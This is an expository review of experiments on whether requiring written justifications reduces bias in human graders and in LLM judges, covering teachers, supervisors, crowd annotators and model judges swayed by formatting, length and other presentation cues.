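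Arguing both sides may matter more than the act of writing. In Liu's robbery case, judges had to give reasons for the verdict they were inclined to reject. Liu also cites an experiment in which car experts were less anchored by a price they had seen if they first discussed reasons against it. A grader who has to say what is right about the plain answer may at least read it carefully. But the Swedish judges also argued both sides, with little or no benefit. The dilution experiments also suggest a risk that a grader who must list the merits of a padded answer will find many.

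Expecting a reader probably does not explain the judges' results in the robbery case, because Liu's instructions did not mention one. In the same dissertation, Liu tested whether expecting an audience affected a separate group of judges, who decided whether an insurer had to pay for a death. Liu told some of them that law students at Peking University would discuss their decisions and reasoning. Of the judges told this, 16 of 25 (64%) awarded full payment, compared with 18 of 29 (62%) of the others.

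This was a weak test of accountability. The students would not know who had written what, and anonymity had also weakened the effect of having a reader in the essay experiments. The judges learned about the students only after reading the case, which in Tetlock and Kim's study was too late to help. A grader might behave quite differently if she knew, before opening the first answer, that a reviewer would question her by name.

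Two more of Liu's experiments raise the possibility that a formal frame of mind is enough to change verdicts. In one, some judges first answered a hard question about a legal definition unrelated to the case. They were then more likely to reach the verdict Liu considered less impulsive (68% versus 46%), though the difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = .056). These judges had not written about the case or spent extra time on it.

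In the other, a kidnapped businessman kills an innocent person to save himself and his nephew. Liu rewrote the legal arguments in more technical language, taking care not to add information. The share of judges who acquitted the man rose from 31% to 56% (*p* = .022). Liu sees this as a benefit of formality, on the theory that legal language calms the emotions. But it is a warning for anyone who grades AI answers, because professional judges acquitted more often when the same arguments were written in a more learned style.

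## Teachers, supervisors and annotators who must justify ratings

Teachers, supervisors and paid annotators rate things as part of their work, so experiments with them resemble the grading of AI answers more closely than studies of court cases or shopping do. Most of these experiments vary how responsible people feel for a rating, and only some require written reasons.

### The same test papers under two names

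*The impact of accountability on teachers' assessments of student performance* (Krolak-Schwerdt, Böhmer and Gräsel, 2013) reports three studies of German secondary school teachers. In the first, 32 teachers marked a fictitious pupil's tests in German and mathematics. Half read that the pupil had a Turkish first name and a Turkish father born in a small village. The others saw a German first name. The test papers were identical, and a separate group of 47 teachers and education students judged that both deserved a mark of 3.5 on a scale from 1 (very good) to 7 (very bad).

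This is a cue-swap test in which different teachers saw the two versions, with eight teachers for each combination of name and instructions.

| Subject | Instructions | Turkish name | German name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Accountable | 3.12 | 3.00 | 0.12 |
| German | Not accountable | 4.00 | 2.83 | 1.17 |
| Mathematics | Accountable | 3.38 | 3.25 | 0.13 |
| Mathematics | Not accountable | 3.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 |

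The name shifted marks by a point or more among teachers who were not accountable, and by about an eighth of a point among those who were. The researchers compared these shifts directly and found a significant difference (*p* = .04). Neither Chaiken's experiment with the likable administrator nor Liu's with the bribe reported such a result. The average of the four marks was almost the same in both groups (3.19 and 3.21), so accountability did not just make the teachers stricter, as it may have done with the students who graded their own essays.

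In mathematics, teachers who were not accountable gave the pupil with the Turkish name the right mark and the pupil with the German name a mark one point too good. A reviewer who checked only the first pupil's work would have found no error in the marking. According to the paper, these teachers were further from the correct mark than accountable teachers in every condition, but their mathematics mark for the pupil with the Turkish name is an exception.

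The study's main problem is that the two groups had different tasks. The accountable teachers imagined that parents who were about to move had asked them which type of secondary school would suit their child. The others imagined that a new pupil had joined their class, and had to form a first impression and judge the pupil's behavior and achievement. A teacher forming a first impression has more reason to take in a pupil's family background. Krolak-Schwerdt and her coauthors accept that their instructions changed both the importance of the judgment and the pressure to be accurate, and explain that they wanted to compare tasks from teachers' real work. The study therefore shows that a pupil's name matters less when teachers recommend a school than when they form an impression, but accountability is only one possible reason.

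Neither group had to give reasons for the marks. All the teachers summarized the pupil in their own words before marking, so summarizing was not enough to prevent the bias. Teachers who were not accountable added an average of 6.25 inferences that went beyond what they had read, compared with 2.19 among the accountable teachers.

The researchers also consider the possibility that accountable teachers noticed the name but kept it from affecting their marks because marking a pupil down for having a Turkish name would be socially unacceptable. If so, accountability may do less to reduce presentation bias than bias based on names, because few graders would be embarrassed to admit that they preferred the better organized answer.

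Another reason for caution comes from a pilot study for the same project, in which 36 teachers rated the academic achievement of 16 fictitious pupils. A pupil's immigrant background significantly affected only the ratings of teachers who were not accountable, while behavior toward other people significantly affected only the ratings of accountable teachers. The researchers regard behavior as useful information about the individual. But if a rating is supposed to reflect academic work, a pupil's kindness to classmates is as irrelevant as Robert's tennis was to his grades in the dilution experiment. Accountable teachers may have replaced one irrelevant cue with another that was easier to defend, although the researchers did not test whether the two groups differed reliably in how they weighted the cues.

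### What the teachers noticed and remembered

In their second study, Krolak-Schwerdt and colleagues measured how long 24 teachers took to read one sentence in a description of a pupil. Fifteen earlier statements had described a familiar type, such as the best pupil in the class. The timed sentence either fitted or contradicted that type.

Teachers who were not accountable took about twice as long to read a contradictory sentence as one that fitted (260 and 132 milliseconds per syllable). Accountable teachers read both at about the same speed (155 and 175). The researchers conclude that the accountable teachers had not put the pupil into a category and so did not notice a contradiction.

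They regard this as a benefit, because a teacher without a stereotype in mind can consider each fact on its own. It could be a drawback in grading, where the grader should notice if a proof assumes a number is even and later treats it as odd. If accountability leads people to read each sentence separately, they could miss errors that appear only when they compare parts of an answer. This may not happen with proofs, since the information in the study contradicted a stereotype of a pupil rather than a logical claim.

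In the third study, forty teachers read a description of a typical "hyperactive child" and another that fitted no type, then wrote down everything they could remember.

| Instructions | Statements recalled, hyperactive child | Statements recalled, no type | False memories, hyperactive child | False memories, no type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable | 32% | 33% | 13% | 15% |
| Not accountable | 21% | 35% | 51% | 19% |

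The last two columns give the share of what teachers wrote that was not in the description. For the hyperactive child, about half of what the less accountable teachers "remembered" was invented, and most of it fitted the stereotype. The two groups did about equally well when there was no stereotype, so accountability did not improve memory in general. A polished answer could mislead graders in a similar way. Someone who has decided that an answer is "thorough" may later remember reading a check of a case that the answer never mentioned.

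All three studies used the same pair of instructions, so the difference in tasks affects the results for reading and memory too.

### School recommendations in Luxembourg

Glock, Krolak-Schwerdt and colleagues avoided part of this problem in *Improving Teachers’ Judgments* (2012) by giving every teacher the same decision to make. In their first study, 54 primary school teachers in Luxembourg read descriptions of 16 fictitious pupils and chose a secondary school track for each. The researchers varied grades, test scores, nationality and parents' social status independently, so a preference for pupils without an immigrant background could not be a side effect of better grades.

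Some teachers imagined being solely responsible for decisions that would shape the pupils' futures. Others imagined giving a colleague a nonbinding opinion. A third group prepared recommendations for a council that would make the final decision, as happens in Luxembourg's schools.

Among teachers who were only advising a colleague, pupils without an immigrant background had 3.2 times the odds of a recommendation for the highest track. The odds ratio was 1.7 for teachers with sole responsibility and 1.8 for those preparing for the council, and neither was statistically significant. All three estimates favor pupils without an immigrant background, and the researchers did not compare them directly, so the study doesn't show that responsibility removed the bias. Teachers with sole responsibility also did not rely more on performance, since grades and test scores both had larger estimated effects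 among the teachers who were only advising.

The second study used a different procedure, in which 60 teachers saw one pupil at a time on a computer and thought aloud while an experimenter recorded them. This time nationality had no significant effect in any group. But the instructions had not made the groups feel differently accountable. On a scale from 0 to 100, the groups rated their own accountability at 77.5, 76.0 and 74.4 on average.

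Glock and colleagues suggest that thinking aloud in front of an observer made all the teachers accountable for how they reached their decisions. If so, explaining themselves reduced bias even among teachers who were only giving an opinion, which would support requiring justification. However, the second study had no silent group for comparison, and the researchers had also changed how they presented the pupils. The estimated odds ratio for nationality in the advice group was still 1.6, about the same as for teachers with sole responsibility in the first study. The evidence that thinking aloud reduced bias is therefore weak.

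The recordings also suggest that how often a teacher mentions something is a poor guide to how much it matters to their decision. Teachers mentioned nationality about as often as test scores, after adjustment for the amount of information about each, but of the two, only test scores strongly predicted their decisions.

### Supervisors who must defend a rating

Workplace ratings provide a more direct test of written justification. In *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance* (Mero and Motowidlo, 1995), 247 undergraduates acted as supervisors in two sessions over two weeks. They watched videotaped scenes of four subordinates, then rated each subordinate. The researchers controlled how well each subordinate performed by varying the proportion of good and bad scenes, so they could check the ratings against a true score.

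Students who had to justify their ratings to the experimenter in writing were more accurate. Unlike the studies of teachers, this experiment combined a rating task, a known right answer and a written justification. It did not separate the effect of writing from the effect of having a reader. As in Tetlock's murder case, all the material was also relevant, so the students had no attractive presentation to ignore.

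Accountable raters also leaned toward what their audience seemed to want, as in Tetlock's experiments. In one condition, students learned that their subordinates' previous ratings had been too low. The accountable students then gave higher ratings than the others.

Supervisors are also tempted to raise low ratings when they must justify them to the people they rate. Employees are much more likely to dispute a rating that is too low than one that is too high, so being generous is the safest way to avoid an argument. Suppose three employees deserve 3, 5 and 8 out of 10, and a supervisor who dreads explaining the two lower ratings gives them 6, 7 and 8. None of them has an incentive to complain, but the average has risen from 5.3 to 7, and the gap between the highest and lowest ratings has shrunk from five points to two.

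Raters may worry about giving poor ratings even when the person they rated won't be present. In *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993), a Virginia Tech thesis, undergraduates who expected to justify performance ratings to one of their own professors appeared to focus on the possibility of giving unfavorable ones. The thesis suggests this focus may be central to how accountability affects appraisals.

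A contractor who grades a client's AI model won't get complaints from the model, but may still expect more questions about low scores than about high ones. Asking the contractor to pick the better of two answers from that model removes this incentive to be generous, because one answer has to lose.

### Annotators who copy out their evidence

Annotators, who label data for pay, often work anonymously and earn a fixed amount per item. *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) tested a very restricted kind of justification with such workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The workers judged whether web pages were relevant to a search, such as one for dogs to adopt. In one version of the job they gave only a verdict, and in another they also had to copy two or three supporting sentences from the page. The researchers compared the verdicts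 on 700 pages with existing judgments by trained assessors.

A single worker's verdict was correct 65% of the time when the worker wasn't asked for an excerpt and 80% of the time when the worker was. Combining five workers' verdicts raised accuracy to 86% without excerpts and 92% with them. These figures were calculated from the verdicts alone, so the improvement came entirely from asking for excerpts.

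Supplying an excerpt added surprisingly little time. Workers who had completed at least 20 items took an average of 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without, though beginners took longer to get used to the excerpts. Workers earned five cents per judgment either way. Three workers who supplied excerpts reached almost 90% accuracy for 15 cents a page. Without excerpts, five workers reached 86% for 25 cents. Excerpts may add more time in other projects. McDonnell and his coauthors cite earlier work in which trusted annotators typically took twice as long when they had to mark supporting passages.

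In a follow-up, *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) checked whether the version with excerpts had simply attracted more experienced workers. In the 43% of the data they still had, accuracy was higher with excerpts among both inexperienced workers (74.7% compared with 61.5%) and experienced ones (78.5% compared with 63%), so experience does not explain the difference. However, workers on Mechanical Turk choose their own jobs, and careless workers, experienced or not, may have avoided the one that required an excerpt.

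Even if the same sort of people took both jobs, requiring excerpts may have worked mainly by preventing careless clicking. McDonnell and colleagues expected this, reasoning that finding a plausible excerpt for a random verdict takes about as much effort as doing the job honestly. Workers had a lot of room to improve in this way. Without excerpts they were right 65% of the time, and they could have been right 54% of the time by calling every page relevant without reading it.

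The researchers also showed one worker's verdict and excerpt to others, who could confirm or change the verdict and had to say why. Accuracy was 85% with one reviewer and 96% with four. This suggests that an excerpt can help a second person check a verdict, and that reviewers don't always accept what they see. But the excerpt came from a web page and was not an argument designed to persuade.

Another idea was to discard verdicts whose excerpts did not resemble anyone else's, which raised the accuracy of five workers from 92% to 96%. The same team later collected about 25,000 judgments for *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018), but according to the 2020 follow-up, the filtering made those judgments less accurate. Filtering this way would also be risky with AI answers, because graders impressed by the same confident opening would copy the same sentence.

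### Reasons in the annotator's own words

Companies that ask graders to "explain your rating" usually want an explanation in the grader's own words, and the evidence for explanations of this kind is weaker. Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016), in *MicroTalk*, asked Mechanical Turk workers whether a sentence implied that a certain person had lived in a certain place. The rules were not obvious. For example, holding national office in a country counted as having lived there, but working in a place did not.

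One group of 51 workers only answered, and their accuracy was 59%. Another group of 116 answered and explained their answers in a text box, and their accuracy was 66%. It rose to 71% after they read an opposing argument and had a chance to change their answers.

Because workers gave each answer before explaining it, the explanation can't have improved that answer. Having to explain may have improved later answers, since workers soon knew to expect it. They could also have learned from opposing arguments they had already read. Drapeau and colleagues say that more experiments are needed to separate these effects, and that they can't rule out a difference in which workers stayed to the end.

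A more basic problem is that in every difficult sentence the researchers picked, the correct answer was that the person had lived there. A worker who said yes to everything would have scored 100%. Explaining their answers may therefore have made workers better at applying the rules, or only readier to say yes. An experiment on grading that used only correct answers would have the same flaw, because lenient graders would appear accurate.

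MicroTalk also found that workers whose explanations had a high reading level (longer words and sentences) were initially no more accurate than workers overall (63% compared with 66%). They benefited more than others from reading an opposing argument, which raised their accuracy to 78%. A sophisticated explanation was therefore a sign that a worker would respond well to criticism, but not that their first verdict was right.

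Kutlu and colleagues review other attempts to collect free-text reasons. In an image-labeling study by Chang and others (2017, not the team that ran the forecasting tournament), asking for justifications did not by itself improve accuracy. Alonso (2009) found that when open-ended comments were compulsory, many workers submitted unhelpful text that was hard to filter out automatically. Excerpts are easier to screen because a computer can check whether they appear on the page.

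Discussing a verdict with someone who disagrees may help more than writing a justification in a text box. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) paired workers who disagreed and let them discuss the question in a live chat. On the same kind of question about where people had lived, discussion raised individual accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 when workers read one prepared counterargument. In a chat, workers have to respond to objections to their own reasoning. The method costs more because both people must be online at once and may have to wait for a partner.

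### Better annotators who still prefer polish

The annotator studies do not justify asking for reasons whenever people compare AI answers. They measured overall accuracy on web pages and single sentences and did not vary how polished the material was, so they cannot isolate the effect of written reasons on presentation bias. That bias could get worse even if overall accuracy rises.

Suppose that 40% of graders click at random and the rest read attentively but are swayed by polish. The correct answer is the more polished one in three quarters of the pairs, and attentive graders pick it 95% of the time in those pairs. When the correct answer is the plainer one, they pick it 40% of the time. Now suppose that requiring reasons makes the random clickers read as attentively as everyone else and changes nothing else. These numbers are invented, but the resulting improvement in overall accuracy is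 similar in size to the one that McDonnell and his coauthors found for single workers.

| Pairs | Accuracy without reasons | Accuracy with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is plainer | 44% | 40% |
| Correct answer is more polished | 77% | 95% |
| All pairs | 69% | 81% |

The company's graders would be wrong more often than before on pairs where polish and correctness conflict, just as less noise made the biased grader in the weighting model less accurate. But overall accuracy would rise by 12 percentage points, so the company would conclude that the rule worked. To detect the increase in errors, it would have to report accuracy separately for the two kinds of pair.

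The kind of excerpt could matter too. If graders must copy a passage that supports their choice, a grader who prefers a padded wrong answer can easily find a fluent sentence to paste. That grader would find it harder to copy a mistake from the rejected answer. In the example from the beginning, a grader who chose "As we all know, in mathematics, 3.11 is greater than 3.8" would have to copy "3.8 > 3.11" as the mistake, and might then check it. Graders asked to copy mistakes would need another option when the rejected answer contains none, and careless graders could overuse it.

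## Model judges that reason before they score

A company can get written reasons for every verdict from a model judge by adding a sentence to the prompt. Whether those reasons improve the verdict depends partly on when the model writes them.

A language model writes one token at a time (a word or part of a word), and all the text so far affects which token comes next. A judge that reasons first therefore picks its verdict with its own reasoning in front of it. Call the item *x* (the instructions, the question and the answers), the reasoning *r* and the verdict *v*. The chance of a given verdict is then

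P(*v* | *x*) = Σᵣ P(*r* | *x*) P(*v* | *x*, *r*).

The overall probability that the judge gives verdict *v* is a sum over every line of reasoning it might write. Each term is the probability of that reasoning multiplied by the probability that the judge then gives *v*.

A judge that gives its verdict first has chosen *v* before writing any of *r*, so those reasons can't affect the verdict. The request for reasons is part of *x*, however, and might have some effect. A human grader, such as a teacher, can work out her reasons before entering a mark and write them down afterwards. Some models do something similar by producing hidden reasoning before the visible reply, so a reply that opens with the verdict may still come from a judge that reasoned first.

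Writing reasons can help because it gives the judge intermediate results, such as "3.80 is greater than 3.11", to use when it picks an answer. But a presentation cue can still affect either step in the formula. Headings might make the judge more likely to write that an answer is well organized, which changes P(*r* | *x*). They might also influence the final choice directly, because the formatted answer is still in the text. That changes P(*v* | *x*, *r*), and the judge may never mention the headings.

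### How one line of reasoning can settle a score

Suppose a judge scores a neatly formatted proof that divides by zero in one step. To keep the arithmetic short, this invented example allows the judge only two lines of reasoning and two scores, 2 or 4 out of 5.

| Reasoning | Chance of writing it | Then scores 2 | Then scores 4 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the organization | 60% | 5% | 95% | 3.9 |
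| Finds the division by zero | 40% | 95% | 5% | 2.1 |
| Overall | 100% | 41% | 59% | 3.18 |

Across runs, the judge is close to undecided. In any single run, though, it writes one line of reasoning and then assigns 95% probability to one score. The standard deviation of the score is 0.98 overall but only 0.44 once the reasoning is written. About 80% of the variance comes from which reasoning the judge happens to write, and someone who sees only one run can't detect this.

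The difference can change which proof wins. A rival proof that reliably scores 3.5 beats the formatted proof's overall average of 3.18. But it loses in the 60% of runs in which the judge praises the organization, because the formatted proof then averages 3.9.

Running the judge many times and averaging the scores would remove this element of luck but not the bias, and it would take more compute. Suppose removing the headings lowers the chance of praise from 60% to 30%. The average score then falls from 3.18 to 2.64, so the headings added about half a point, even though the judge responds to each line of reasoning as before.

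A judge that scores immediately may produce a different distribution of scores from the one in the bottom row of the table. Only an experiment can show whether reasoning makes a judge better or worse.

### A short explanation narrows the range of scores

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines the probability a judge assigns to every possible score. Developers usually keep only the most likely score, but they can instead take the mean, weighting each score by its probability. In one illustration, two short stories tie because the judge's most likely score for each is 5, but their means are 3.84 and 3.31, which shows that the judge favors one of them.

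The judges were GPT-4o and three smaller open models. They scored answers from 1 to 9, either immediately or after writing a brief explanation. The answers came from two standard test sets that give a preferred and a rejected answer to each question. The study used 2,985 questions from RewardBench and 1,132 from MT-Bench on which human raters were unanimous.

The explanation narrowed the distribution in every case that Wang and colleagues report. When GPT-4o scored single answers from RewardBench, the average standard deviation was about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 with one. Judges that gave scores were more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons that used the mean. The table shows how often each judge gave the preferred RewardBench answer a higher score when scoring one answer at a time, with ties counting as half.

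| Judge | Mean score, explained | Mean score, not explained | Likeliest score, explained | Likeliest score, not explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 88.0% | 85.1% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7% | 79.3% | 69.6% | 72.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8% | 72.1% | 60.4% | 62.7% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6% | 75.2% | 64.3% | 66.0% |

Dropping the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points with mean scores, but by only 1.4 points with the most likely scores. Most of the harm from explaining therefore comes from losing information about close calls. Developers who read only the written score don't see that information even when the judge gives no explanation.

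Wang and colleagues suggest that the smaller judges do worse because they commit to a single line of reasoning. That is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o's distribution narrowed more than Llama's (62% compared with 41%), yet GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, while Llama's fell by 6.6. Committing to one line of reasoning presumably does little harm if the reasoning is usually good.

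The result also depends on whether the judges score answers or pick the better of two. When they had to pick, the smaller models did much worse without explaining their choices. Prometheus agreed with the human raters on 75.4% of MT-Bench questions with an explanation and 33.4% without one, which is worse than guessing.

### Step-by-step analysis, formatting and length

Soumik tested five judges to measure more directly whether reasoning makes a judge less susceptible to presentation, which accuracy on these test sets does not show. For *style bias*, the judges compared 50 pairs of answers, seeing each pair in both orders. The answers in a pair had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other used formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. The right verdict was a tie, so the bias score is the share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one.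 A score of 1 means that the judge always chose the formatted answer.

For *verbosity bias*, the judges compared 50 answers with expanded versions that were meant to add no new facts and were on average 2.8 times as long. A positive score means the judge preferred the longer version.

Soumik also used 200 pairs of answers from LLMBar, in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. This is the closest test here to a choice between a plain correct answer and a polished wrong one. The table compares an ordinary prompt with one that required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict.

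| Judge | Style bias, ordinary prompt | Verbosity bias, ordinary | Verbosity bias, step by step | LLMBar, ordinary | LLMBar, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 80.0% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 0.06 | 74.0% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 66.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.26 | 73.4% | 76.4% |

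Step-by-step analysis reduced style bias from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro. Both judges still strongly favored formatting.

Asking judges to analyze the answers step by step did not reduce their preference for longer answers. That preference grew in three judges and stayed the same in Gemini Pro, while Claude went from slightly preferring the shorter version to slightly preferring the longer one. GPT-4o changed the most, from almost neutral under the ordinary prompt to clearly favoring padding after step-by-step analysis. Soumik suggests that a more elaborate prompt may lead the judge to treat the longer answer as more thorough. People who listed reasons before rating analogies found far more similarities than differences, and a judge that works through a padded answer may likewise find more to praise.

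A bias score based on 50 pairs has a standard error of up to 0.14, so the change for any one judge could be partly chance. The judges also did not simply reward length. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, they chose the complete answer at least 92% of the time after step-by-step analysis, though on only 25 pairs.

Some preference for formatting may be reasonable, because headings and lists can make a technical answer easier to read. Under the ordinary prompt, Claude and Gemini Pro chose the formatted answer every time in mathematics, and Claude showed no preference in creative writing. To see whether people share the preference, Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs without knowing which side would be formatted. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time. GPT-4o was close to that at 53%, while the other four models ranged from 73% to 97%. Two annotators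 are too few to set a standard, but the gap between them and the Gemini models is large.

### A judge that stops calling ties

The judges also compared 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench. Step-by-step analysis brought Claude into agreement with the human verdict on 29 more pairs, a gain of 7.3 percentage points. The other four judges gained two points or less. Soumik's paper is inconsistent about whether Claude's gain remains significant after correcting for the 20 combinations of judge and method tested. It does under one of the paper's two statistical tests (*p* = .0009) but not under the other (*p* = .004). Claude also started with the lowest rate of agreement with people, 58%, and reasoning only brought it roughly level with the others.

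The gain came with a sharp drop in ties. Under the ordinary prompt, Claude called 98 of the 400 pairs a tie, almost as many as the human raters did (97). After step-by-step analysis, it called only 14. It must therefore have disagreed with the human raters on at least 83 of the pairs they considered tied, and all of its net improvement came from pairs in which they had picked a winner. This resembles the narrowing that Wang and colleagues found, because a judge that had often called ties now usually picked a winner. GPT-4o, however, called more ties after step-by-step analysis.

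Another of Soumik's methods improved Claude's agreement with people without reducing its style bias. The method combined step-by-step reasoning with scores on five criteria and asked for each verdict twice, with the answers in both orders. Agreement rose to 69.5%, Claude's highest under the main methods, but style bias was 0.73, higher than under the ordinary prompt. A developer who looked only at agreement would choose this method and get a judge that favors formatting at least as much as before.

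The ordinary prompt in this experiment also asked for reasoning with the verdict, so the experiment does not compare judging with reasons to judging without them. Reasons written after the verdict could not have improved it, but if the judges wrote them first, the experiment understates the total effect of reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro by default reasons before it answers, which may be why an instruction to do so hardly changed its accuracy.

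### Turning a model's thinking on and off

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen 3 models with and without "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before replying. Because the prompt stays the same, this comparison is cleaner than one that adds an instruction to explain.

The models were small, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and compared each pair of answers from RewardBench in both orders. With thinking, the largest model's accuracy barely changed on ordinary chat (from 95.1% to 96.1%), but it rose from 77.1% to 96.1% on mathematics and code, and from 60.1% to 78.8% on Chat Hard, where difficult comparisons often set correctness against style.

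Jayarao and colleagues then tested the same model for bias on a sample of 1,000 items. To test for verbosity bias, they had another model pad the rejected answer, using only items with a verifiable answer. The judge scored 73.9 out of 100 for consistency without thinking and 83.5 with it. Thinking also raised the score from 86.6 to 91.8 when the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, and from 89.2 to 93.8 when it mentioned that one assistant volunteered at an animal shelter. On Chat Hard, however, naming an answer's supposed author affected the judge slightly more with thinking on.

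This is the most favorable evidence that reasoning makes model judges less biased, but the verbosity result has three weaknesses. The paper calls the scores consistency in one place and accuracy in another. If they measure accuracy, a judge that is better at finding errors will score higher even if padding affects its verdicts just as much. The scores also reflect random changes in verdicts, so a judge whose verdicts vary less by chance will look less biased.

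The third weakness is that only the rejected answer was padded, so a judge biased against padding would do well on this test. Lukassen and colleagues found this bias in five LLM judges from 2026. The judges' median accuracy fell from 97% to 85% when the better answer was padded, but hardly changed when the worse answer was padded.

### Solving the problem before comparing the answers

A prompt can also specify what the judge should work out. Under the ordinary prompt in *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the judge compares the answers and gives a short explanation before its verdict. Under an alternative prompt, it must first solve the user's question step by step and then compare both answers with its own.

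All six judges were more accurate with the second prompt. The relative gains ranged from 0.8% for GPT-4-Turbo (about half a percentage point) to 7% for GLM-4 (about 4.5 points). The smaller gains could easily be chance, since these judges changed between 7% and 15% of their verdicts when they were given the same prompt again. The test also compared two kinds of reasoning, and it measured accuracy, not whether solving the problem first makes a judge less swayed by presentation cues.

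One of the case studies shows that a judge can explain its verdict without checking the facts. The question was whether "laughter" belongs on a dictionary page that runs from "lever" to "litter". One answer correctly said no but claimed that "laughter" comes after "litter" in the alphabet, when it actually comes before "lever". The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote several sentences of reasons, called this answer accurate, and preferred it to a more casual one. When the researchers rewrote the answer in an angry tone, the judge again gave several sentences of reasons, repeated the false claim about the alphabet, and called the answer accurate, but chose the other answer because the tone might put people off.

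*Rethinking LLM Judges* (2026) tested different forms of reasoning on competition mathematics that people had already graded. Free reasoning often made the judges less consistent and did not significantly change their agreement with human grades. Structured reasoning did better, and often improved agreement compared with grading immediately. The pattern was strongest in models built for reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1. A structure can also require the judge to record its evidence before expressing a preference.

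The most reliable method, however, was to have the judge compare the student's solution with a reference answer. This was among the three best methods for all five models and the best for three of them. It also did better than more elaborate procedures, such as having models debate the grade.

A correct reference answer gives the judge something to check against that does not depend on how well the student writes. In Jayarao and colleagues' experiment, giving the largest model a stronger model's answer raised its accuracy on mathematics and code from 77.1% to 85.7% when it judged without thinking. With thinking and no reference, its accuracy was 96.1%. Many questions have no trustworthy reference, and someone who has one may not need a model judge if the answers are short and exact.

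### Judges that write no reasons

Lukassen and colleagues' experiment allows another comparison, because they gave the same prompts to eight models that return only probabilities and seven ordinary LLM judges that wrote a short explanation before each verdict. Two of the probability-only models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are versions of one of those judges, Qwen3.8-27B. The table shows how many verdicts per 100 each cue changed beyond chance.

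| Cue | Perplexity Decider (no reasons) | Clef (no reasons) | Qwen3.8-27B (explains) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 26 | 27 | 6 |
| Swapping the order of the answers | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| An invented citation on the better answer | 38 | 34 | 29 |
| An emotional tone on either answer | 29 | 29 | 35 |
| Padding on the better answer | 2 | 6 | 10 |

The claim about majority opinion had much less effect on the judge that explained itself than on the two that did not. A sample reply from a different judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, suggests how an explanation might help. That judge wrote that popularity does not measure accuracy, and then chose the better answer. Once written, such a statement can influence the verdict. But explaining did not help with emotional tone, and the judge that explained itself reacted more to padding on the better answer than the other two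 did.

Lukassen and colleagues point out that their experiment can't isolate the effect of the explanation. The models that return probabilities also had extra training, received prompts in a different format and gave verdicts in a different way. Explanations don't guarantee good judgment either. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the two older judges, explained every verdict, but swapping the answers changed 37 more verdicts per 100 than chance would explain. It also overlooked broken reasoning in about a third of cases.

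The judge that wrote explanations was also less consistent. Qwen3.8-27B repeated 91% of its verdicts on one set of questions, while Perplexity Decider and Clef repeated all of theirs. This may be because a judge's reasoning can change each time it writes a new explanation. That can happen even at a temperature of 0, the setting used here for Qwen, because small numerical differences can change an early word and everything after it.

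### Why the results differ

Some of the results on Chat Hard look contradictory. GPT-4o did better without a brief explanation (79.8%) than with one (75.2%), using mean scores for single answers. Qwen 3 4B did far better when it could think first.

The two models reasoned in different ways. A brief explanation may do little more than state the judge's first impression and commit the judge to it. Longer reasoning leaves room to test a step, find a mistake and revise the verdict. The models also differed in accuracy before they reasoned. Thinking raised Qwen's accuracy from 60.1% to 78.8%, about the same as GPT-4o's with no explanation. A judge that already picks the better answer more often has less room to improve by explaining its choice.

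Thinking helped the larger Qwen models most in mathematics and code, where a judge can write out the steps and check them. Lukassen and colleagues cite a similar result for Jev, one of the models that return only probabilities. Jev came within three points of GPT-6 on tasks where a judge could tell the verdict directly from the text, but fell behind on mathematics and code. When the verdict depends on a policy, a checklist may help more than thinking. On safety questions, detailed criteria raised Qwen 3 4B's accuracy to 95.3%, compared with 87.7% for thinking. The differences between tasks fit the research on people, which found that explaining a judgment helps more on analytical tasks than on intuitive ones.

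Reasoning can't make up for a lack of ability, though. Even with thinking on, the smallest Qwen model scored below the 50% expected from random guessing on both Chat Hard and safety questions.

Most of these figures also come from models well behind today's best. Soumik ran his experiments between April and June 2025. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, the order of the answers affected judges from 2026 much less than the two from 2024, but emotional tone affected the newer judges at least as much. A developer should therefore measure a current judge's style bias instead of assuming that it still favors formatting by 0.7, or that it no longer does.

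### Better checking can hide an unchanged bias

Reasoning can make a judge's verdicts more stable under a cue-swap test without reducing the weight it gives to presentation. The weighting model from the beginning, in which the grader gave polish a weight of 0.6 with noise of 0.5, shows how. Suppose that reasoning raises the weight on correctness and leaves the weight on polish unchanged. The table gives the chance of picking the correct answer when neither answer is polished and when only the wrong one is. The numbers are invented.

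| Weight on correctness | Neither answer polished | Wrong answer polished | Accuracy lost to polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 42% | 42 points |
| 0.7 | 92% | 58% | 34 points |
| 1.2 | 99% | 88% | 11 points |

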